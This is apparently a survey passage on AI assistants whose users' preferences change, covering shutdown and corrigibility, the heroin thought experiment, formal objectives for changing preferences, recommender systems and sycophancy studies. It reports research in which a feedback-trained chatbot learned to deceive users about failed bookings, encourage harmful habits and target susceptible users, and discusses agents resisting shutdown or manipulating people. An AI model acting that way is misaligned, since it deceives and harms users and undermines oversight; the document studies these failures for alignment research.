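Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example of an AI that no action of the person's can correct, and show that a different response model fixes it. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks, with two blocks left to place, one each. Shape X needs both blocks at the side, and shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. She wants X and goes first. The robot assumes that she acts as though she were building alone, in which case someone who wants X always places her block at the side, and someone who wants Y does so half the time. If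 the robot's prior probability for X is b, then seeing her place a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

and no further, however rational it thinks she is. With b = 0.2 the result is one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes Y. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants Y, and places its own at the side. She gets Y either way. This happens whenever b is below one third.

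The remedy is a robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal. It infers that someone who wanted Y would have placed her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean X. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. This supports Steiner's argument, because a machine that expects people to communicate is easier to correct than one that only watches them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the result for games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. The remedy can fail when the person isn't signalling. Someone who wants Y but isn't thinking about signals will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then put its own in the wrong place. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the signal-reading robot still gives people more control over the outcome, which is true in this example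 for anyone who knows what each placement signals.

Other researchers try to make shutdown independent of what the AI has inferred about the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already aims at a human's utility, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown and does not interfere with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that no one has yet shown that such agents are hard to build, at least for the catastrophic cases that worry people most. He describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

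Such a preference depends on what the person says, so the agent must also not want to control what she says. Thorstad separately requires that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. Drugging her before she can speak would break that rule. Hiding the flaws in a house might break it too, if the AI did so to avoid a complaint, but the colloquium's AI hides them because it thinks she may enjoy it. Soares and colleagues' original definition covers this case by also requiring that the agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, but Thorstad sets that clause aside.

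## What changes when preferences are modelled as changeable

If Armstrong's AI could represent a change in the person's preferences, it could explain her craving more naturally by inferring that she disliked heroin until the dose made her want it. But it would still have to decide whether to satisfy her earlier preference or her new one.

### One person with several utility functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this choice. The group includes Russell and Dragan, co-authors of the original assistance game. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with states s, actions a, a transition rule and one utility function. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has a utility function U_θ for every θ in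 a set Θ, and its transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ. Unlike in an assistance game, θ can change at every step, and the AI's action can affect the change. Each θ amounts to a different self of the same person, and each self has opinions about the whole of her life, including the times when another self is in place.

In this model, θ can change even when a person's tastes do not. Carroll and colleagues define a person's utility function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to her then. If the method cannot separate her preferences from her mood, hunger or false beliefs, a change in any of these changes θ. They doubt that anyone will ever have access to a single true utility function behind these changing ones.

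In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI maximizes the total score, with each step scored as Bob would score it at the time. Over n steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100(n − 1) and leaving him alone totals 10n. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves him alone. With three, they are 100 and 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

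Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every self the AI could bring about. The natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the conspiracy-theorist Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them.

One definition of influence compares an AI's policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different sequences of selves she might pass through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her. The definition doesn't require the AI to be trying to change anyone. It would apply even if the AI's only objective were to act as randomly as possible and random actions happened to change people.

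Influence in this sense is very hard to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two carry the same information. An assistant may therefore influence someone merely by asking what she wants. Inaction can also be hard to define, since a news feed has to show something.

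### Eight ways to choose which self judges

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would then come to hate being a poet and would score each step of that life at −10.

The paper compares eight objectives that an AI could pursue on behalf of someone whose preferences change. The table shows what an AI pursuing each objective would do to Bob over three or more steps, and to Derek.

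| Objective | Which self judges | What goes wrong | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step's self judges that step | It pays to turn people into selves that give higher scores | Exposes him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The last self judges everything | Earlier objections count for nothing | Exposes him | Keeps him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | The first self judges everything | It locks in whatever the person wanted at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet |
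| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on those selves | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Each step's self, but the AI may not influence him | It often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The current self judges the next step only | It ignores later effects and makes the AI less capable | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet |
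| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Somebody has to pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Every self compares the policy with inaction | It often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Derek's case shows that an AI can respect someone's original wishes and still influence his preferences. Under the initial objective, the AI acts on his ambition by making him a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he is miserable and no longer wants it. Under the final objective, the AI keeps him a poet for as long as it can, then lets him stop just before the end, apparently so that the outcome is judged by his ambitious self, who never had to live as a poet.

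An AI that maximises the real-time objective can intervene even when both a person's current self and the self it would create prefer to be left alone. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and an intervention at 0. The intervention changes her into a self who scores everything 20 points higher, so she then scores being left alone at 25 and the intervention at 20. Both selves prefer being left alone. But over two steps, leaving her alone scores 5 + 5 = 10, while intervening once and then stopping scores 0 + 25 = 25, so the AI intervenes. Adding these scores assumes that 20 points mean the same to both selves, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

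A designer also can't prevent harmful influence just by limiting how far ahead the AI plans. Under the real-time objective, an AI has a reason to convert Bob if it plans three steps ahead, but not if it plans two. But a shorter horizon can encourage clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later. An AI that looks one step ahead uses it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

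### When every self has to agree

The last objective in the table requires *unambiguous desirability*. If V_θ(π) is the expected total utility of policy π according to self θ, and π₀ is the inaction policy, then the AI may follow π only if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't make better for any self without making it worse for another. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide whether one self's 100 outweighs another's −100.

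Influence can pass this test. Taylor, a character in the paper, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade her to do either. She would come to prefer whichever career she took up, but all her possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the test allows the AI to push her in either direction.

Such agreement is rare, because one dissenting self is enough to rule a policy out. The natural Bob prefers inaction to any exposure, so the AI may not show him anything. The set Θ also includes every self that the AI could create, even if it never does. Suppose an AI could talk someone into fearing doctors. That possible self would object to a reminder about a medical appointment, so the AI may not send one, even though the actual person would welcome it. The condition therefore becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, and an extremely persuasive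 AI would be allowed to do almost nothing.

The test can also permit influence that looks much like manipulation, because it depends on how each self evaluates the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always falls one short of his target. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self gets what he wanted, and his anxious self also prefers drinking more to drinking less. An AI following the unanimous objective would therefore frighten him. Left alone, Charlie would have scored his situation at −1. After the AI's influence, he scores it at −5, because he now worries about his health and still misses his target.

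### Armstrong's AI as a maximiser of final utility

The heroin model can be rewritten as a DR-MDP with two selves. The comparison is an addition to both works, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose the person has U(-) when the AI leaves her alone, and a forced dose changes her utility function to U(++). If θ(a) is the self she has after the AI does a, then an AI with the final objective scores its two actions as

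F: U(++) scores a forced dose at 2

not-F: U(-) scores being left alone at 1

These are the scores that U(++,-) gives, so U(++,-)(a) = U_θ(a)(a). The same holds for all 25 of Armstrong's functions, since each entry scores only its own branch. The AI that believes in one unchanging utility function therefore gives each action the same score, and makes the same choice, as an AI that knows it is changing her and scores each action by the preferences she has afterwards.

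Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any way of choosing which of a person's selves, with their differing preferences, judges the outcome, there is an ordinary decision problem with a single fixed utility function that has the same best policies. The construction records the full history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is whatever value the chosen objective assigns to that history. Knowing that an AI serves a fixed utility function is therefore not enough to tell which self's preferences it serves, because the choice between selves is built into the function.

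With the two selves written separately, other choices become possible.

| Whose preferences count | Score of F | Score of not-F | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has afterwards (final) | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin on her |
| Those she has beforehand (initial) | −1 | 1 | Leaves her alone |
| Those she has beforehand, if she already craves heroin | 2 | −2 | Forces heroin on her |

The initial objective protects someone who has never taken heroin, and it avoids comparing different selves' scores across the two branches. The final objective does compare them, so its decision would change if 2 were subtracted from all the craving self's scores, because the forced dose would then score 0 against 1. The lower scores would fit her behaviour equally well. The subtraction would not affect the initial objective or the unanimity test, since neither compares one self's score with another's.

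But the AI has to describe her as two selves, and it has to know what each self thinks about the situation she isn't in. If it still describes her as one person with U(++,-), it has only one self to consult, and a forced dose passes the unanimity test by 2 to 1. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a normative assumption. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows the selves and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between selves remains difficult even with perfect knowledge of them.

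### Lock-in

The last row of the table shows the danger of the initial objective. If the AI meets the person when she is already addicted, it judges outcomes by her craving for the rest of her life. If she recovers by luck, it will force heroin on her again, because her addicted self would have wanted it to. Bob's AI does the same if he is a conspiracy theorist when they meet. If he happens to lose his beliefs and asks the AI to stop, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories until he believes them again.

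Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, after the fear that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies. They consider a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and then plans many conversations ahead. If the user initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months would not necessarily help, because if the chatbot has kept them from changing, he will express the same ones.

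An AI may also try to keep people from discovering new tastes. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make soup together in the cooking game Overcooked. The person likes carrying plates and has no interest in carrying onions, but doing a job makes her like it more. Under the initial objective, the robot has a reason to stop her from delivering onions, even when delivering one would help the team, because she might start to enjoy it and carry fewer plates. Under the real-time objective, the robot has a reason to make her like carrying onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so she could do a job she enjoys more often. It could block the plates until she starts carrying onions and comes to enjoy it.

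### Which changes are objectionable

Most people would say that the AI should listen to the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give a second example that is mathematically identical. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has exercised she is glad and wants it to nudge her every time. Many people would side with the later Diana. Any objective that depends only on the mathematics, however, has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

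The heroin model has the same weakness. In each of the following cases, a person seeks more of something only because the AI acted.

| What the AI does | Why she then wants more | Have her basic tastes changed? | Would most people object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces heroin on her | The drug creates a craving | Yes, on the usual view | Yes |
| Gives her a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal | Without another dose she feels ill | No, she disliked feeling ill all along | Yes |
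| Gives her one sock | A single sock is of little use | No, she simply has a use for its pair | No |
| Gets her to try strawberries | She has learned to like them | Yes | No, if it only encourages her |

An AI that assumes she is rational, and takes how strongly she seeks something as a sign of how much she enjoys it, would approve of all four actions. An AI that refused to change anyone's tastes would reject the heroin and allow the sock, but it would also reject the strawberries and might allow the withdrawal drug. So asking whether her preferences have changed doesn't identify the actions people object to. With the withdrawal drug, the AI only needs to recognise why she seeks the second dose, and doesn't need to choose between selves.

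How the AI influences someone's preferences also matters. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong objects both to forcing heroin on someone and to stopping her from learning anything about how her tastes might develop. Gentle encouragement lies between these extremes, but he warns that forcing and arguing may be almost the same for an extremely capable AI. If the AI can predict which argument will persuade each person, its argument may be as hard to resist as force, and the person's agreement no longer shows much.

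Philosophers have proposed tests for nudges, the small changes by which institutions steer people's choices. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. A forced dose of heroin could pass this test, because the drug also changes how she judges. Richard Pettigrew objects to the test for this reason and suggests that she should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Heroin would then fail. Making her like strawberries might still pass, even if the thought of them makes her feel sick now, because Pettigrew asks for her overall judgement, which can give some weight to what she will enjoy later.

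Another approach is to use the preferences she would have if she knew more and thought more clearly. This gives plausible answers about heroin and strawberries, but nobody can observe the ideally informed version of her, so an AI would have to guess what she would want. In the DR-MDP, this is the privileged objective, with outcomes judged by the preferences of a self that no policy can reach.

Other researchers look at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow people's later moral judgements when those reflect better-formed preferences, and may ignore changes that come from noise. To apply this, a designer has to know what caused the change. Kanwal and Tran distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to a person's values and sense of who she is. They want AI systems to ensure that preferences develop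 in a coherent, well-informed way that people endorse on reflection. On this view, the AI cannot treat a craving as a change of mind, because someone may crave heroin desperately and still not want to be an addict. This is hard to express in the DR-MDP, because each self scores states and actions but cannot directly score the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for these changes.

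The question has practical uses, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot can change moral judgements for at least two weeks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, needed a rule to distinguish an AI distorting a user's values from an AI helping her develop them. Its signs of distortion include a user later saying that the AI talked her into a moral position, or adopting the AI's view wholesale and afterwards rejecting it. The user must also blame the AI's influence herself, and regret about an action alone does not count. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations when the only evidence is a transcript. But it depends on the user objecting later, so it would miss influence that worked completely, as in the heroin model, where the person asks for more and never complains.

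### Whether the AI is manipulating her

Whether Armstrong was right to call his AI manipulative depends on the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from her. Armstrong's AI could openly and sincerely announce that it was about to force heroin on her because she would want it. By this definition, it would be coercing her but not manipulating her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which it considers a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

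*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses four criteria for manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Whether the heroin AI meets the criteria of incentives, intent and harm depends on whose model we use.

The paper uses causal diagrams to measure incentives. Roughly, an AI has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it. In the heroin AI's own model, nothing can change her utility function, so the AI has no incentive to try. In the DR-MDP with two selves, an AI with the final objective always forces the dose and so changes her. Whether the dose harms her also depends on which utility function we use.

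The paper's test for intent is whether we can understand the AI as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The heroin AI clearly plans to force the human to take heroin. It is less clear that it plans to make her crave heroin, because in its model the craving only reveals that she likes being forced to take it.

Armstrong and Mindermann meant their regret-based definition of overriding to separate manipulative advertisements from informative ones. As described earlier, it gives no answer until somebody settles which utility function is the person's. They also show that it permits some drastic interventions. If an agent replaces an irrational person's whole way of acting with one that perfectly maximises her own utility function, she has nothing to regret, so the agent has not overridden her, even if it did this by brain surgery. They acknowledge that their definition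 doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. They also reach the uncomfortable conclusion that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone irrational.

There is a good case that the heroin AI does not manipulate her, since it has no plan to change her mind. A doctor who misreads a patient's symptoms and gives her the wrong drug has harmed her but hasn't manipulated her. Calling the AI manipulative could also mislead its designers. They might search its reasoning for a plan to change preferences, find none, and conclude that the AI is safe, when the fault is in its response model.

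The opposing argument is that the AI selects actions according to how strongly they change what she wants, just as it would if it were deliberately trying to produce cravings. Suppose it could force any of three drugs on her, and knows that she would afterwards be indifferent to one, mildly seek another and desperately seek the third. If it assumes that she is rational, the drugs score 0, 1 and 2, while leaving her alone scores 1, so it picks the drug that creates the strongest craving. If that drug no longer caused a craving, the AI would no longer choose it. A defender can reply that a restaurant also serves the dishes that customers come back for. But customers usually come back because they liked the food, and whether this is also true of heroin is the point in dispute.

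The second case is stronger if the definition is meant to protect people. A definition that relies on the AI's own model does not count an AI as manipulative if its model is wrong enough, and the AI's good intentions do not help the person in the heroin model. Judging the AI by its effects, compared with what would have happened without it, avoids this problem. But this standard would also count a friend who talks someone into trying strawberries as manipulative, so anyone using it still has to say which changes are legitimate.

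## What trained systems and current algorithms show

The heroin AI exists only as a calculation, but systems in use can change what their users want, or at least what they say they want. Researchers have measured this in simulations and in studies with real people. The failures they have found mostly resemble Taylor's two-model agent, which interprets people's reactions by a fixed rule and picks actions that produce high-scoring reactions. No experiment has yet isolated the failure in the heroin model, where a single consistent agent has a wrong response model. Current assistance-game algorithms are the natural place to look for it, but so far their designers have tested them on tasks where it is unlikely to appear.

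### What the algorithms assume about people

Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a world like the video game Minecraft. The program picks a house plan at the start of each episode and shows it only to the person. The pair gains a point for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and loses one for each block that takes it further away. The assistant can't change the plan or what a correct block is worth, so the game doesn't involve compound utility functions.

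The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, and they compared eight, four of which are in the table. A lower error means the simulated person better predicted the moves of real people building alone.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error to build well | 12.23 | 100% |
| Learns to build well and plans ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
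| Imitates recordings of real people | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitates recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The first two models of people act almost optimally, as the usual rationality assumptions say people do, and they are the worst at predicting real people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the fourth, which learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working with this simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's own building moves from 245 to 179. Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation.

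The assistant resembles Taylor's two-model agent in that it predicts the person's next move and her plan with separate parts of its neural network. During training, however, the simulator scores the assistant by the simulated person's actual plan, so the assistant gains no reward from a mistaken belief about that plan. This way of scoring, which Shah recommended, protects a real player only to the extent that she behaves like the simulated one. In one variant, the researchers scored the assistant only on its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could act instead.

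Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same method for chatbots, with a language model playing the user. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have since treated conversation as an assistance game in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). To decide whether to ask a question or act at once, their assistant simulates a user with one of the likely intentions, generates her answer, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing it. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

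The users in these tests were also language models. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one playing her, so the assistant coped with at least some error in its response model. However, the user's intention stays fixed, and no question in these tasks could override it. The design also leaves a little room for the two-model fault, because the assistant uses one method to generate imagined answers and another to score how well each intention fits them. Its forecasts and interpretations are therefore not guaranteed to agree.

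Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the person's sequence of preferences before play and prove that some such restriction is necessary. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has two signals, and she and the assistant score a point whenever the assistant identifies her preference. Over T rounds, at least one preference comes up no more than a third of the time. If they had used the two signals for the other two preferences, they would have scored at least 2T/3. But if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how they have played, it can always pick one that they convey with a probability of at most a half. On average, they then fall at least T/6 points short of 2T/3, however they learn.

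The proof assumes a hostile Nature, but a person's tastes don't change out of hostility. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that an assistant would do badly with ordinary people. The paper's measure of success is a more awkward problem, because it would miss manipulation. It compares the pair's score with that of the best fixed strategy for the preferences that actually arose. An assistant that gave someone a craving in the first round and satisfied it in every later round would score almost as well as that strategy, so its performance would look nearly perfect.

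Their assistant also sees the payoff after each round, unlike the machine in the original game. In a real product, the payoff would have to come from something like a user's rating, which the assistant may be able to influence.

Other work treats different things about the person as fixed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that her goal is fixed and that she knows the robot's prior, so she can work out what it will conclude from her move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that earlier attempts to model people's mistakes assume that the way people choose never changes. By contrast, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that deliberately steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about their goals. Such a robot has to interpret behaviour that it has provoked, and its model of how people respond is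 likely to be wrong about that behaviour.

### Recommenders that shift simulated tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender system with simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. At each step a user sees a selection of items and chooses one by the Boltzmann rule. The better the item matches her current taste, the higher her engagement. Her taste then moves towards whatever she expects the system to serve well, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made them choose more predictably around 80 degrees, and much more predictably around 270, so a system could get more engagement by moving their tastes to either region.

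One recommender was trained to maximise engagement at the next step only, and another to maximise it over the long run. A third also planned for the long run, but it maximised the sum of all three scores in the table.

| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | The same choices judged by initial tastes | The same choices judged by tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
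| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalties for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31 per cent, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The planning recommender had driven most users into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, although it had no incentive to plan for it.

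This is closer to Taylor's failure than to Armstrong's. The fixed scoring rule counts engagement as success, and the recommender learns which selections lead to high scores later. It has no beliefs about what users really want, so a wrong response model cannot be the cause. Users' tastes actually change in this simulation, so the recommender isn't misreading them either. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues class such recommenders as pursuing the real-time objective.

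The simulated users were susceptible by design. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning will find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but it provides little evidence about how common such strategies are.

The researchers also tried to predict the shifts before deployment by fitting a model of users to 7,500 past histories. The fitted model overestimated how well the long-run recommender would score by users' initial tastes, predicting 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. The method requires an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. When the researchers used a wrong rule, the model predicted choices less well, and they suggest that designers could treat poor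 predictions as a warning. That warning would not appear with the heroin AI, because its wrong response model ends up predicting the person perfectly.

### Chatbots trained to earn approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from its users. In each round it talked to users simulated by language models, mostly copies of the same one, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The chatbot started with safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test conversations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings.

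| Setting | Why users approve | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs | She wants encouragement | To encourage her |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | She cannot see the failure | To say that it had made the booking, or to talk her out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | If she tries it she enjoys it, and rates later replies more highly | To leave out the risks |
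| A user asks about politics | She likes agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In the third setting, as in the heroin example, the chatbot gets the user to do something, she enjoys it, and her later approval counts in the chatbot's favour. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. In the other three, the chatbot only has to learn what each user will approve of, and doesn't need to change anyone.

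When the researchers made only 2 per cent of users in the first setting likely to reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

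This is another example of the first failure. The training counts a thumbs-up as success however the chatbot obtained it, and does not measure what the user wanted. There is only weak evidence of the second failure, a mistaken belief about the user. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The heroin AI would give the same sort of explanation and believe it. But this chatbot had learned its behaviour without writing any reasoning, and it sometimes misread the user's description to make a justification fit. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

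They did not repeat the experiment with real users, because it would have been costly and raised ethical problems.

### What agreeable assistants do to real people

A single conversation with an agreeable chatbot can affect how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study compared the two groups after the conversation and measured intentions, so it does not show whether anyone went on to apologise.

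*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Users of the agreeable chatbot still preferred friends and family over the chatbot for advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral one. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

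Talking to a chatbot can make people more likely to prefer one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had initially preferred a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

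These people's choices alone don't show whether their tastes changed or they learned something. After the conversation they rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to choose it again. Similarly, people who had wanted an AI but talked to a person became more willing to choose a person. This could be the strawberry case, where someone discovers that she likes a thing after trying it.

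Some results are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 decision problems. The advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. On average, participants seem to have discounted the flattery and used the information that came with it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users rated a deliberately objective assistant lower for respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47), but rated an ordinary assistant about as highly as the sycophantic ones. If that pattern holds, a system trained on ratings may be under more pressure to avoid bluntness than to flatter.

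The studies of agreeable chatbots show that people can give the most approval to the assistant that leaves them with worse judgement. A system trained on that feedback could exploit this, and an assistance-game agent that treated approval as reliable evidence of benefit would have a wrong response model. The studies do not show a system exploiting feedback, because the researchers decided beforehand how each chatbot would behave and did not train it on the participants' reactions.

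*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead her into false beliefs. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### An experiment to isolate the second failure

In the heroin model, the AI chooses an intervention because its wrong response model makes the aftermath look good. Some experiments described earlier show part of this failure. In one, a robot with a mistaken list of someone's options inferred the wrong preferences and chose badly, but it had not created the situation that misled it. To test for the whole failure, a researcher has to know what people really want, and can arrange this by paying them.

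Suppose each participant has a card listing what a red token is worth to her. On the plain card, a red token always costs her 10 pence. On the twisted card, it costs her 10 pence if she sees a calm screen but earns her 20 if she sees a rushed one. The assistant picks the screen, and she then accepts or refuses a token. The rushed screen costs her 1 penny and, at the last moment, turns the refuse button into a second accept button, so everyone who sees it accepts, whatever they meant to do. All the participants have the plain card. The assistant knows they all have the same card and is 99 per cent sure it is the plain one.

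At first, an assistant that assumes people always give the answer they mean to give will choose the calm screen, because the rushed one scores 0.01 × 20 − 1 = −0.8 and the calm one 0. Then it reads the records of earlier participants, who refused on the calm screen and accepted on the rushed one. Only the twisted card fits. The rushed screen now scores 19, so the assistant uses it, and each participant loses 11 pence. An assistant that knows about the buttons learns nothing from what people do on the rushed screen and stays 99 per cent sure of the plain card. For this assistant the rushed screen scores

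0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 20 − 1 = −10.7

and it keeps to the calm one.

Taylor's two-model agent can also choose the rushed screen, so the experiment needs a way to distinguish it from a consistent agent. Suppose the two-model agent starts out 70 per cent sure of the plain card. Its forecaster correctly predicts that everyone accepts on the rushed screen, but the agent interprets every answer as 80 per cent reliable. It therefore expects its probability for the twisted card to rise from 0.30 to 0.63 if it uses the rushed screen, whereas a consistent agent expects no change on average. Everitt and Hutter's rule, which forbids actions where the forecast and the response model disagree, would stop the two-model agent from using the rushed screen and would not affect the consistent one.

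The cards leave out the hardest part of the heroin case, because a rushed screen clearly doesn't change what a red token is worth. They also specify how the two branches compare, which the heroin AI could never have learned from behaviour. This helps here because any loss must then come from the response model.

A researcher could also replace the assistant with a language model and give it the two cards and the records, but no explanation of the buttons. The model might well infer that the buttons are misleading, since people have written a lot about such buttons, so a harder test would use an intervention whose effects nobody has described. The researcher could compare the model's choices with those of an explicit Bayesian agent. If that agent assumes that people give the answer that is better for them 80 per cent of the time, it chooses the calm screen after reading one record from each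 screen and the rushed screen after reading two from each. A language model with the same fault should also switch to the rushed screen as it reads more records, even as its predictions about the participants improve.
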